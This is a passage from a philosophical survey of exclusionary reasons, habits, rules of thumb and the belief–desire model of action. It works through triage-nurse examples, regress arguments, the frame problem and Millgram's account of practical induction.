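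This is convincing about Ann, but less so where two considerations are equally strong and only one of them seems to count. Heuer discusses a person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. A neighbour's brunch would be more fun, but that isn't a good reason to break the promise, whereas an elderly relative's urgent need for help may be. Suppose that the promise has a weight of 8, and that the brunch and the relative's need each have a weight of 10. If the person simply weighs them, either one defeats the promise, but if the promise excludes her own enjoyment, only the relative's need can.

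One could answer that the brunch loses its weight once she has promised to be elsewhere. But then the promise is not only a consideration itself but also changes how much other considerations count, which is most of Raz's point.

Perry's 1989 article distinguishes objective from subjective exclusionary reasons, which Raz treats as one idea. An objective exclusionary reason, such as a promise, would change what a person ought to do. A subjective one is a reason not to rely on her own judgement of what she ought to do, and it makes sense as a strategy for someone who knows that her judgement is unreliable. Perry suspects that the objective kind may not be coherent, because it is unclear how a reason could still bear on what someone ought to do if she ought not to act on it. This position is subtler than the one Himma attributes to Perry, that exclusionary reasons are really strong first-order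 reasons.

He then generalises the subjective kind. Someone who distrusts her judgement can give a consideration more or less weight than it seems to her to have, and exclusion is the special case in which she gives it zero weight. Suppose Lindqvist knows that loud complaints impress her too much. A loud patient seems to her to score 6 points for urgency, 4 of them from the complaints, and a quiet patient seems to score 5. If she halves the points for complaints, the loud patient scores 4, and if she excludes them, he scores 2. In both cases she sees the quiet patient first.

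On this view, which an instrumentalist could accept, exclusion has no authority of its own. Lindqvist should discount complaints only because doing so helps her respond to the reasons she already has, such as how ill each patient is.

Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, offers a more thorough reduction. Excluding a reason might mean that one shouldn't act for it, that it no longer bears on what is right, or that one shouldn't go on thinking about it. Raz always insisted on the first meaning. Moore thinks that people who talk about moral duties usually have the second in mind, and that they are mistaken. On his view, the good that someone could do by breaking a moral rule always counts in favour of breaking it, but the badness of breaking the rule nearly always outweighs that good. He compares this to water behind a dam, an image that Raz suggested to him. All of the water raises the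 level, but a person standing in front of the dam sees none of it until it spills over.

If Moore is right, small considerations should add up, which they wouldn't do if they were silenced in McDowell's sense. They do seem to add up in cases of life and death, since most people would break a promise to prevent a disaster. But Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, gives an example in which they don't. A teacher's fondness for a student is no reason to raise his mark, and growing fonder of him wouldn't justify raising it even slightly.

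### Choosing which reasons to act on

A different objection is that people can't choose which reasons they act for. Daniel Whiting argued in 2017, in a line that Adams quotes, that "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason." Colin can choose a school, but it seems he can't also choose to be moved by his son's interests and not by the fees. Moore had similarly argued in 1989 that motives cause actions and that people don't choose which causes will operate on them.

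Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, replies that exclusion requires only that the excluded motive not be what gets the person to act. A woman with a rule against smoking may still feel the pull of a cigarette, as long as the pull doesn't make her light one, and some people manage that. A rule that required her to stop wanting cigarettes would be much more demanding, and often unreasonable. Similarly, a pilot ordered to bomb the village where her children live has a reason not to do it, and it would be odd if the order also required her to feel no pull from that reason.

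The reply works best where acting on the excluded motive would lead to a different choice. If the cheap school is also the best one for his son, Colin will choose it anyway, and he may have no way to make sure that he didn't choose it for the low fees.

Heuer's version of the theory avoids this problem for promises to do something, though Colin's unusual promise is about his reasons. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may keep the promise for any reason, including that she expects to enjoy the lunch. The exclusion applies only to breaking the promise, which she mustn't do for an excluded reason.

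This creates a new difficulty, because people can violate an obligation without acting for an excluded reason. Heuer imagines Sophie, a doctor who forgets one of the tests that her patient needs before surgery. Sophie has violated an obligation, but forgetting something isn't acting for a reason. Heuer therefore adds that people ought to do whatever the balance of the non-excluded reasons supports. She recognizes that this could make the original idea redundant, since Sophie would then be in the wrong whether or not she had acted for an excluded reason. She responds by deriving the new requirement from the old one. A person who is fully aware of her reasons, and knows that some of them mustn't guide her, can decide only by the others.

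The derivation keeps Raz's emphasis on what guides people, but it applies to Sophie only indirectly, through what a more attentive doctor would have concluded. It would be simpler to say that certain reasons don't count in certain decisions, without referring to motives.

### Reasons that don't count for a certain kind of choice

On Adams's account, an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from counting towards a particular kind of choice. Adams models this on the rule in American criminal trials that excludes evidence the police obtained illegally. The jury must ignore a coerced confession, for example, even if it is true.

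Suppose Kelly, a vegetarian, is looking at a hamburger. Its tastiness is normally a reason to eat it. If someone has put something rotten in it, it is no longer tasty, so nobody has that reason to eat it. Philosophers call this undercutting. Kelly's vegetarianism doesn't make the burger less tasty, but it means that tastiness doesn't count towards Kelly's choice of food, and making the burger tastier wouldn't change that. Kelly may still regret missing it, and its tastiness is still a reason for a friend who eats meat to finish it.

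On this view, Ann's case is a poor guide to exclusion because it depends on her circumstances. If she had an alert partner who could assess the investment, or time to sleep on it, the exclusion would no longer apply. Kelly's exclusion and the teacher's come instead from the kind of choice each is trying to make.

The account depends heavily on how one describes a choice. A soldier under orders should normally disregard his own view of the mission. If he is ordered to commit an atrocity, he should disobey, for the sort of reason that his role usually excludes. Adams says that such a reason applies when it is strong enough to outweigh the importance of acting as a soldier on that occasion. So the soldier still has to weigh his role as a whole against the harm, though he doesn't weigh each order on its merits. This may lend some support to Himma's view. But it still matters what the soldier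 weighs, since a mission that is only slightly unwise gives him no reason to disobey.

### Exclusion as a bar on reconsidering

On a more modest reading, which applies to decisions and personal rules, an exclusionary reason is a reason not to *reconsider* them. Hatzistavrou finds this idea in Raz's account of decisions. A person reconsiders a rule when she judges afresh whether it is a good one and is willing to change her mind.

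This leaves her free to think about it in other ways. Hatzistavrou imagines a diplomat who has given up smoking. While he is negotiating the release of some prisoners with a dictator, the dictator offers him a cigar, and he smokes it because he decides that refusing might harm the talks. On holiday, he asks what people smoke in the local water pipes before deciding whether his rule covers them. He has made an exception and then interpreted the rule, but he never asked whether giving up smoking was a good idea. He could even go through the arguments for smoking to pass the time, as long as he wasn't prepared to act on them.

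Moore rejects exclusion elsewhere but accepts something like it for earlier decisions. He holds that people often have good grounds to think an earlier decision reflects their reasons better than a new one would, and that this gives them a reason not to reopen it. This is close to Bratman's view of when it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan.

The reading doesn't cover every case, so Hatzistavrou uses it alongside Raz's own. A smoker who lights up on a sudden urge hasn't reconsidered anything, so a bar on reconsidering doesn't explain what she did wrong. Ann hasn't made a decision yet, so she has nothing to reconsider. Hatzistavrou sets cases like hers aside, because it is unclear whether an incapacity such as a bad headache is an exclusionary reason or just a first-order reason not to make a financial decision.

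### Whether a priority is a reason, a goal or a structure

If Raz or Adams is right, Colin's promise is a normative reason, since it is a fact that bears on how he should decide. But the promise is distinct from his disposition to disregard the fees. He could make the promise and then think about little except money, or he could ignore the fees out of carelessness about money without having promised anything.

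People can deliberately adopt a priority. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman describes policies about whether to treat a certain desire as a reason when deciding what to do. A woman who knows she is vindictive might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to get even. A father might decide to give a lot of weight to time with his children, while thinking that a life with more work would be just as good. Bratman holds that such policies help make people's choices their own, partly by connecting what a person does at different times.

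A policy of this kind is a goal about goals. It represents an outcome, that the woman deliberates in a certain way, and it combines with her beliefs. For example, if she learns that she is most vindictive late at night, she can put off answering hostile letters until the morning. So a policy about weights isn't in a separate layer, even if it changes the effect of all her other goals.

Not every priority can come from a policy, though. Suppose Lindqvist had a policy behind every weight she gives to anything. Any of these policies could conflict with something else she cares about, and she would then have to give the policy itself some weight. That weight would need another policy, and so on without end. At some point she must weigh one thing more heavily than another without a policy for doing so. This is a structural fact about how she decides, like the threshold of an agent in the Tileworld,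 and it determines how her reasons combine but is not itself one of her reasons.

Some structural facts of this kind are still part of a person's goals. If Okafor weighs safety heavily, that may just be how strongly she wants her patients to be safe. The same goes for a lexical order, if she cares about speed only when choosing between equally safe options. But people also give weight to things they don't want for their own sake, such as loud complaints. Suppose Lindqvist comes to accept that loud patients are no sicker than quiet ones, but still sees the loud ones sooner. A nurse with the same aims and beliefs might not. Lindqvist no longer has her old reason, and her tendency to be impressed by noise is no reason to see anyone first. The weight she gives to noise passes all three tests for a separate layer. The debate about exclusionary reasons doesn't show how common such weights are,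 because it is about which considerations ought to count in a decision, and these may differ from the ones that move people.

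## Whether everything reduces to desires and beliefs

If Lindqvist sees loud patients first while accepting that they are no sicker, her tendency looks like neither a goal nor a belief. Some philosophers would reply that it must be one or the other, because nothing else could move her to act. Others think that desires and beliefs can't lead to action without a further disposition that connects them.

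### Desires as dispositions

Beliefs and desires differ in what should happen when they don't match the world. If Lindqvist believes that the waiting room is empty and then sees twenty people in it, she should give up the belief. If she wants it to be empty, the sight of twenty people is no reason to stop wanting that. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Michael Smith, in a 1987 article and again in *The Moral Problem* (1994), explained it by what the two states do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to persist and disposes her to bring p about. He then argued:

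1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Only desires are states that the world has to fit.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

This doesn't yet cover habits, since people may not act for a reason when they act from habit. But someone who wants to reduce habits to desires can use Smith's account of desire directly:

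5. A disposition to bring something about is a desire.
6. A habit that moves a person to act is a disposition to bring something about.
7. So the habit is a desire.

Looking back on the book in 2024, Smith still held the view behind the original argument, that Hume was right about the nature of motivation. Philip Pettit had objected at once, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments don't settle the central issue between Hume's followers and their opponents.

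Premise 5 takes a side in a dispute about what desires are. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the idea that desires are essentially motivational the main dogma of the subject, because philosophers often assume it and rarely defend it in detail. The main rival view is that to desire something is to see it as good. Tamar Schapiro's *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?* discusses a version on which a desire is an outlook that makes parts of the world stand out as calling for action, and argues that this concept of desire is deeply ambiguous. On such a view, Okafor's tendency to notice grey skin might count as a desire simply because of how we define the word.

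Premise 6 is weaker than it looks. On Smith's account, a desire disposes a person to do different things depending on what she thinks will work, but a habit only disposes her to do one thing in one kind of situation. Suppose a patient comes in with both arms in plaster. If Okafor wants to know his pulse, she will feel for it at his neck. If she only has a habit of reaching for the wrist, she will find plaster there and won't look for another way. So by Smith's definition, a habit of this kind isn't a desire to know the pulse.

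Attributing a much narrower desire to Okafor, just to reach for the wrist, adds nothing to the explanation if the only evidence for the desire is that she reaches for it. Thomas Nagel made the same point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), though he was defending the power of reasons rather than habits. He contrasted hunger, which simply comes over a person, with the desire to go shopping that she forms when she finds the refrigerator empty. He granted that whenever a consideration moves someone to pursue an end, we can say that she desires the end. But this may be true only because the consideration moved her, in which case the desire can't explain why it did.

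Smith's defenders can say that explanations by dispositions are often informative. We learn something when we hear that a glass broke because it was fragile, and not because someone hit it with a hammer. Maria Alvarez, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, argues that a glass can be fragile without ever showing it, but that we can attribute a desire to a person only if it has shown itself in some way, though not necessarily in action. Someone who envies a friend's success may realise that she wants recognition too, before she has done anything to get it. So there can be evidence of a desire to reach for the wrist besides the reaching itself. If Okafor felt let down whenever a colleague had already taken the pulse, or thought about wrists on the way to work, we could reasonably say that she had this desire. Most habits come without such evidence.

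Peter Railton's chapter in the same book defines desire more narrowly. On his account, a desire starts with a favourable feeling towards an outcome that a person represents. The feeling makes her expect the outcome to be good and motivates her to pursue it, and the feeling grows or fades depending on whether the outcome is as good as she expected. A lawyer who longs to become a partner will probably want it less if each step towards it disappoints her. Habits as Miller and colleagues describe them aren't desires by this definition, because disappointment has no direct effect on them. Stored values do respond to disappointment, but they don't represent any outcome, so they meet only part of the definition.

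Nagel's point also shows that Smith's conclusion is weaker than Hume's, because everyone who acts could have a desire even if reasoning alone produced it. Sinhababu (2009) considers it truer to Hume to add that reasoning can change desires only with input from desires the person already has, since otherwise reason would seem to control the passions. But this addition doesn't help reduce habits to desires and beliefs, because people don't usually acquire habits by reasoning.

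### Desires in the background

People often act without thinking about what they want. Pettit and Smith argued in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) that a desire can still be at work in such cases. They distinguished a desire in the background, which helps to produce a decision, from one in the foreground, which the person also takes into account when deciding. Someone who gives money after a flood usually thinks about the people who have lost their homes, not about her own desire to help them. But someone who smokes to get rid of a craving is thinking about her desire, and a pill that removed it would do just as well as a cigarette. The donor would hardly see a pill that removed her desire to help as a substitute for giving.

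This removes one easy argument for a separate layer. Okafor can think only of the man's grey skin and still be acting on a wish to keep him from harm. The same is true of the woman grinding coffee, Carruthers's example of action without a goal.

We can still test for a background desire by changing the person's beliefs. If Lindqvist sees loud patients first because she wants to treat the sickest, she should stop once she accepts that they are no sicker. She doesn't stop, so that desire is at most part of the explanation. She might instead want the noise to end, in which case wearing earplugs should end the tendency. If she tries every plausible remedy of this kind and still sees loud patients first, it becomes hard to say which background desire explains the tendency.

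### Rules of thumb as implicit beliefs

A rule of thumb looks more like a belief about what works than like a desire. The argument for reducing it to one goes as follows:

1. Someone who follows a rule of thumb acts as if the rule worked.
2. Anyone disposed to act as if something were true believes it, perhaps without realising.
3. So someone who follows a rule of thumb believes that it works.

Her desire for some end and her belief in the rule then explain what she does. This explanation is plausible for much of what the nurses do. If asked why she looks at breathing first, Okafor would say that fast breathing is a bad sign, and new evidence could change her mind.

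Premise 2 is too strong, though. Shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded, and a careful person does this even with a gun she has just unloaded and doesn't believe is loaded. She still has a related belief, that the rule prevents accidents. Cases where the person rejects the related belief too are stronger counterexamples.

Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, gives a realistic example. Alice has spent a lot of money on video-conferencing equipment that works badly, and she must either patch it or buy a new system. She knows the money is gone either way and is no reason to keep the old equipment, but she can't stop thinking about the waste. She eventually buys the new system, but takes much longer to decide than she would have if the old one had been obviously obsolete. Premise 2 implies that Alice believes past spending matters while also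 knowing that it doesn't.

People sometimes have contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis recalled thinking that a street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that such beliefs belong to separate compartments of the mind, which guide a person in different situations. But Lewis corrected his beliefs when he noticed the conflict, while Alice's conflict continues even though she has noticed it. Even if her mind has compartments, something has to determine which one guides her at a given moment, and it would be odd to call that another belief.

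Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic, associative state that is more primitive than belief. An alief can make a visitor tremble on a glass walkway over a canyon even while she fully believes that it is safe. Brownstein and Madva (2012), in *The normativity of automaticity*, accept that such states are useful for explaining action but think that Gendler exaggerates how insensitive they are to norms. If they are right, a state can respond to some standards of good conduct without being a belief.

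### Choices and utility functions

A more mathematical argument avoids looking inside the person at all. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions of consistency on choices between uncertain prospects. He proved that if a person's choices meet them, there are probabilities p and utilities u such that she always chooses an option with the highest expected utility,

EU = Σ pᵢuᵢ,

where i runs over the possible states of the world and uᵢ is the utility of what the option would bring in state i. The argument for reduction then runs:

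1. A consistent person chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.
2. The probabilities are her beliefs and the utilities are her desires.
3. So her beliefs and desires account for all her choices, and nothing is left over for heuristics or habits to explain.

Premise 1 follows from the theorem, but it applies only to consistent people, and a simple rule of thumb can make someone inconsistent. Suppose a nurse compares patients two at a time. If their pain scores differ by two points or more, she sees the one in more pain first. Otherwise, she sees the one who has waited longer first.

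| Patient | Pain score | Minutes waited |
|---|---|---|
| Carr | 7 | 10 |
| Dean | 6 | 20 |
| Ewing | 5 | 30 |

She puts Dean before Carr, and Ewing before Dean, because in each pair the scores are close and the patient she puts first has waited longer. But she puts Carr before Ewing, because their scores differ by two. No utility function can represent these choices, since it would have to give Dean a higher number than Carr, Ewing a higher number than Dean, and Carr a higher number than Ewing. The psychologist Amos Tversky found in 1969 that rules of this kind can lead people to make circular choices.

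We could restore consistency by counting "seeing Carr when Ewing is the alternative" and "seeing Carr when Dean is the alternative" as different options. But if we are always allowed to divide options like this, any pattern of choices becomes consistent, and we no longer learn anything about the person by representing their choices.

Premise 2 has a deeper problem, because very different processes, such as planning and relying on stored values, can lead to the same choices. Even the formula isn't unique, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000. Replace every probability p with b = 9p + 1, and suppose that the person ranks options by

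V = Σ bᵢuᵢ − Σ uᵢ.

Since this equals 9 × Σ pᵢuᵢ, she will make the same choices as before. A gamble with a 70% chance of 10 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 7 and a V of 7.3 × 10 − 10 = 63. A certain 6 units has an expected utility of 6 and a V of 10 × 6 − 6 = 54. Both formulas favour the gamble. But b isn't a probability, because it runs from 1 to 10. Since both formulas fit her choices, the choices alone don't show that she has p in her head rather than b, or that she has either.

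A utility function can still be a very useful summary of what someone will choose. It is less useful for predicting what she will do when the way she makes decisions changes. If she starts using a different rule of thumb because she is tired, we can write down a function that fits her new choices only after we have seen her make them.

### The tortoise and the missing step

The arguments against reduction are often regress arguments. They show that if every action needed a certain kind of thought before it, that thought would need another, and so on without end.

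These arguments follow the model of Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but not that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks it to accept a further claim (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then asks it to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list of premises keeps growing.

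The same thing can happen with action. Suppose Okafor wants to keep the grey-skinned man safe and believes that she must see him now to do it, but she doesn't move. We might remind her that people should take the necessary means to their ends, and she might come to believe this too. But if she needed that belief to get from her first two attitudes to the act, she will need another to get there from all three. At some point she has to go from what she wants and believes to doing something, and her readiness to do that can't be another belief.

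This argument refutes the view that every disposition is a belief, but not the belief–desire model. Davidson never claimed that people must believe the model to act on their desires, and on Smith's account a desire already disposes a person to do what she thinks will satisfy it.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked what he called the intellectualist legend. According to this legend, as the political theorist Linda Zerilli quotes Ryle's description, people behave intelligently only if their abilities are "somehow piloted by the intellectual grasp of true propositions". Weatherson sets out a version of Ryle's objection in which three claims lead to a regress:

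1. To act intelligently, a person must first call to mind some knowledge relevant to the act.
2. Calling knowledge to mind, when she does it well, is itself an intelligent act.
3. Some public acts, such as moves in chess, are intelligent.

A chess player would then have to call something to mind before her move, and something else before that, forever. Jason Stanley, who defends a form of intellectualism, rejects claim 2. People call things to mind automatically, and Stanley thinks they can do this well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson replies with the case of Suzy, who has to predict whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but parties that Jack attends usually go badly. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will be fine. It was smart of her to think of Jack. It would have been stupid to stop and consider an alien invasion,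 even though she'd have reached the same answer. If this description of Suzy is right, claim 1 is false.

Stanley also suspects that appealing to skill only moves the problem, since something would have to connect the skill to its use. Weatherson answers that skills are dispositions, which need only the right circumstances to set them off. A string disposed to sound middle C when struck needs nothing more than the strike to produce the note. But knowledge is arguably a disposition too, so in principle it could also end the regress. Weatherson accepts this for simple games, where a player can go through every option in turn. In most of life there are too many options, and people need skill to bring the right ones to mind.

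### Deciding how to decide

Anyone who tries to spend the right amount of time thinking faces a similar regress. Suppose a woman is about to spend an hour comparing mortgages and wonders whether the comparison is worth an hour. She could work that out in six minutes, but she could also ask whether working it out is worth six minutes. Answering that would take her 36 seconds, and so on.

If each stage takes a tenth as long as the stage it is about, the total is 60 + 6 + 0.6 + …, or about 67 minutes. She would have time for all of the stages, but she has to finish each shorter one before she begins the longer one, and because there is no shortest stage, she has nowhere to start. In practice she just starts comparing mortgages, or gives up. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution and learning have already found good procedures. This avoids the regress in the same way, because people then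 use procedures they didn't choose by calculation.

### The frame problem

Knowing where to start also means knowing what to leave out. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical form of this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. A program that uses logic to reason about its actions needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, such as that painting a chair doesn't move it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Programmers have since dealt with much of the technical problem by having the program treat each fact as unchanged unless it has information to the contrary.

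Philosophers took up a broader version of the frame problem, which is how any agent can tell what is relevant without checking everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its plan. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it stays outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant things to ignore.

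Oscar Wilde is supposed to have said of a witty remark that he wished he had said it, and the painter James McNeill Whistler replied, "You will, Oscar; you will." Weatherson points out that Whistler can't have picked the best from a list of every possible reply, even unconsciously, because there are infinitely many. He must have started from a short list. Most people can see that the reply is clever, so they mainly lack the ability to think of it.

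A defender of belief could say that Whistler knew which replies were relevant, and that this knowledge guided him without his having to recall it first. Weatherson thinks this is coherent but wrong, because people can have such knowledge and fail to use it. Suppose Bob, a student, is working on a hard puzzle about fractions. He knows that it often helps to turn such puzzles into puzzles about pairs of whole numbers, and would say so at once if anyone asked. But nobody asks, the trick doesn't occur to him, and he never solves the puzzle. Another student might know as much as Bob and want the solution just as badly, yet think of the trick in the first minute.

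Weatherson is more tentative about skill without knowledge. Ross, an economics student, quickly picks the right model for an exam question, but he thinks the model works because real people are perfectly rational. His belief that the model is relevant seems too lucky to be knowledge. Ross still has the belief, so his case counts against reducing skill to knowledge but not against reducing it to belief.

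### What people rely on when they don't deliberate

Christine Korsgaard holds that a person acts rationally only if she sees a consideration as a reason and is moved by seeing it that way. She imagines a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. He has a desire and a belief, and they cause him to act, but he is not being rational. Korsgaard adds that conditioning him to do the correct thing wouldn't make him more rational, because he has to connect the desire and the belief himself.

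Peter Railton replied in 2004 that seeing something as a reason can also just happen to a person. If the man needs to recognise a reason before his action counts as his own, it seems he should also need to recognise a reason for that recognition. Korsgaard answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what it is to act at all, and that people follow them without treating them as further premises. This ends the regress, but if people can actively follow a principle without first recognising a reason to, it is no longer clear why they can't respond to an ordinary reason in the same way.

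Railton developed this idea in *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009). A fluent agent responds to reasons through competences she doesn't have to supervise. When a ball rolls into the road, an experienced driver slows down before thinking that a child might follow it, but she can still be responding to a good reason. Deliberating also takes competence, since an agent has to notice when a question needs thought and when she has thought enough. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton 2014) defends spontaneous judgements on similar grounds, drawing on research that treats the emotional system as a flexible learner rather than a set of fixed reactions.

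Arpaly and Schroeder argue that deliberation is itself an action. They conclude that the processes it rests on can't be deliberate or even voluntary, and that deliberating is a valuable tool that people use from time to time. As Koi explains in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, they attribute these processes to the brain's reward system, and so to intrinsic desires. They therefore use a regress to defend desire, whereas Weatherson uses one to defend a kind of skill that isn't knowledge. Koi worries that the reward system doesn't distinguish authentic desires from ones that a person's surroundings have trained into her. If so, the theory may also count some learned tendencies as desires, even though the person herself would call them mere conditioning.

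### What a regress proves

These arguments have a common core:

1. Whenever a person deliberates, she relies on some disposition, such as a readiness to notice certain things or to draw certain conclusions.
2. If she had to deliberate about every disposition before relying on it, each deliberation would require an earlier one.
3. Nobody can complete a series of deliberations that has no beginning.
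4. So whenever a person deliberates, she relies on some disposition that she hasn't first deliberated about.

Even if every deliberation relies on some unexamined disposition, it need not be the same one each time. On Monday Okafor might use her usual ranking of symptoms to judge whether she notices the right things, and on Tuesday she might rely on what she notices to judge the ranking. So although she can't examine all her dispositions at once, the regress doesn't prevent her from examining each of them eventually.

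The conclusion also leaves open whether the disposition she relies on is a desire, a belief that guides her directly, a skill, a habit or a mixture of them. Hubert Dreyfus thought of unreflective bodily skill as a ground floor beneath conceptual thought, and Zerilli notes that this seems to fit well with Ryle. But the regress gives no reason to assign everything people do without deliberating to a single level.

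Carroll's argument also doesn't show that these dispositions are separate from goals. It requires a readiness to take the means to an end when one wants the end and sees the means. Two people with the same goals can't differ completely in this readiness, because someone who never took the means to anything wouldn't have goals. The readiness therefore fails the test of independent variation, and is better seen as part of having a goal. What comes to mind can vary much more freely. Bob and the quicker student have the same goal and the same knowledge, but only one of them thinks of the trick. This difference, rather than the regress, makes what comes to mind a candidate for a separate layer.

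## Accounts on which goals are formed from heuristics and experience

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people begin with habits and learned reactions, and that goals develop out of them. Bob and the quicker student, for example, both want to solve the puzzle about fractions, but they weren't born with that goal.

### Ends that arise within habits

The American philosopher John Dewey took this view in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He thought that habits keep people active before they aim at anything in particular. When something blocks a habit, or two habits conflict, a person stops and tries out possible actions in her imagination. If one of them seems to resolve the difficulty, she pursues it, and the result she expects becomes her goal. Dewey pointed out that people were already throwing and shooting when they set up targets, which they did to make the activity more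 effective and more interesting.

Hitting a target is a goal in the sense used here, since an archer pictures doing it and adjusts her aim to the wind. But the target also serves the shooting that led her to set it up, so she can move it further away if it becomes too easy to hit. Dewey could therefore say that people reason about ends as well as means, which Hume denied. An instrumentalist might answer that the archer wanted to enjoy herself all along and chose the target as a means to that. This may be true once she knows what makes shooting enjoyable, but she had to shoot for a while to find out.

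### Millgram's design argument

The philosopher Elijah Millgram has a more systematic argument. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that instrumentalism suits creatures about as simple as migrating birds. Winter comes at the same time every year, so evolution can give a bird a desire, triggered by the season, to fly south. People's ways of life change much faster. For example, some people used to specialise in supplying whale blubber for lighting houses, an occupation that has vanished.

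In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Millgram calls people "serial hyperspecializers", because they become extremely specialised and can move from one specialisation to another. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, quote his real example of a dancer who went on to work for an architecture firm that specialised in theatres, then in an IT department, and later as a vice-president of a bank. Millgram contrasts people with an imaginary species, Piltdown Man, whose members take up one specialisation early in life and can never change it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

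1. People can enter an open-ended range of occupations, including ones that nobody foresaw when they were born.
2. What is worth doing, and what counts as doing it well, differs from one occupation to another.
3. So neither evolution nor upbringing can have supplied all the goals that people will need.
4. People must therefore work out new goals, standards, priorities and guidelines after they enter an occupation.
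5. They can't judge their first efforts by standards they haven't developed yet.
6. So they need signals that work at least roughly in any occupation, such as pleasure, frustration, interest and boredom.

Millgram asks what equipment creatures would need to live as people do. He doesn't claim that evolution selected people for their ability to change careers.

Suppose a photographer takes up clay animation. She knows how to light a face, but not how to make clay seem alive. At first she tries to make every frame as beautiful as her photographs, which bores her and leaves the films stiff. Then she makes a figure hesitate before sitting down, and likes the result much more than she expected. She tries hesitations in other scenes, finds that most work, and comes to care more about timing than about single frames. Interest and boredom have directed her attention, and pleasure and frustration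 have helped her compare the things she tried. She now has a goal she didn't have as a photographer, and she orders her priorities differently.

### Practical induction

Millgram calls this kind of learning practical induction. It generalises from experiences of what turned out to matter to a conclusion about what is worth pursuing, whereas ordinary induction generalises from observed cases to a belief, such as that clay dries out under hot lamps.

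In the interview, Millgram uses his own career as an example. He went into philosophy to establish results that others could build on, and came to think that there are no such results, because other philosophers always take apart whatever is proposed. But he unexpectedly found it rewarding to attempt solutions and to dismantle other people's, so he concluded that philosophy was worth doing anyway. He adds that people can avoid large disappointments by trying out parts of an ambition first. Someone who dreams of opening a restaurant could work in a kitchen for a few weekends before she borrows any money.

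How far people can rely on such experiments depends on what pleasure measures. Millgram thinks it mainly registers changes in how well a person's life is going. In a simple version,

pleasure now = welfare now − welfare a little earlier.

If the photographer's welfare rises from 4 to 6, then to 7, and then stays at 7, her pleasure is 2, then 1, then 0. Pleasure is therefore useful for comparing things she has just tried, but a poor guide to whether she should stay in a life that is good and no longer improving.

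Pleasant surprises can also mislead. A gambler may get several in her first week, and the players in Cushman and Morris's game returned to pursuing blue after a lucky win on green. If practical induction is a kind of reasoning, and not just conditioning, a person must be able to ask whether her experiences were a fair sample and discount those due to luck.

### How much people have to work out for themselves

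Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, doubts that many people change specialisation substantially. Academics who want a permanent post usually have to build on their dissertation for years, and coal miners often resist retraining. Douglas admits that much of this evidence is anecdotal, since most statistics track changes of job, not specialisation. She also argues that extreme specialisation isn't a fixed fact about people, because it depends partly on what universities and other institutions reward.

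Even someone who enters only one occupation has to learn its standards, but she may not need practical induction to do so. Okafor and Lindqvist probably learned most of what matters in triage from nurses who already knew it. If most people learn their standards from teachers and colleagues, practical induction is needed mainly by those who start something new or find that the old standards no longer work.

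In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen grants that specialists in different fields can't follow one another's arguments, but thinks outsiders can still find reasons to trust some of them. For example, people who know nothing about aeronautical engineering can see that planes generally don't crash. Nguyen's subject is trust in experts, but the example suggests a limit to the claim that each occupation has its own goals, because engineers' standards serve a goal that passengers share, even if only engineers understand those standards.

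Millgram also argues that a change in someone's standards can be so deep that no single agent persists through it. He imagines a Jewish philosopher in 1930s Germany whose policies are to follow his supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. To survive under the Nazis, the philosopher has to abandon all three. The example shows how quickly good policies can become dangerous. But the philosopher presumably wanted to stay alive before and after the change, and that goal gives him a reason to abandon the policies.

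Lumsden and Ulatowski broadly support Millgram's view but want more emphasis on people who have several specialisations at once. The photographer might still take portraits in the mornings, for instance. If a portrait and a film are due on the same day, the standards of photography and animation won't determine which to finish first, so she needs a priority that comes from neither.

### Whether the signals serve a fixed goal

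An instrumentalist can accept that people learn in this way and still deny that they acquire new goals. Perhaps the photographer has had one goal throughout, to feel good, and has discovered that well-timed clay figures are a means to it. Practical induction would then be ordinary learning about means.

If she only wanted satisfaction, she should be glad to take a pill that provides it and leave the film unfinished. Many people in her position would refuse. She seems to treat her satisfaction as evidence that the film is going well, just as a driver uses a fuel gauge without wanting the needle to point to "full" for its own sake. Evolution may have shaped such feelings because they helped people survive, but she needn't have that end in mind, any more than the bird does when it chooses which chick to feed.

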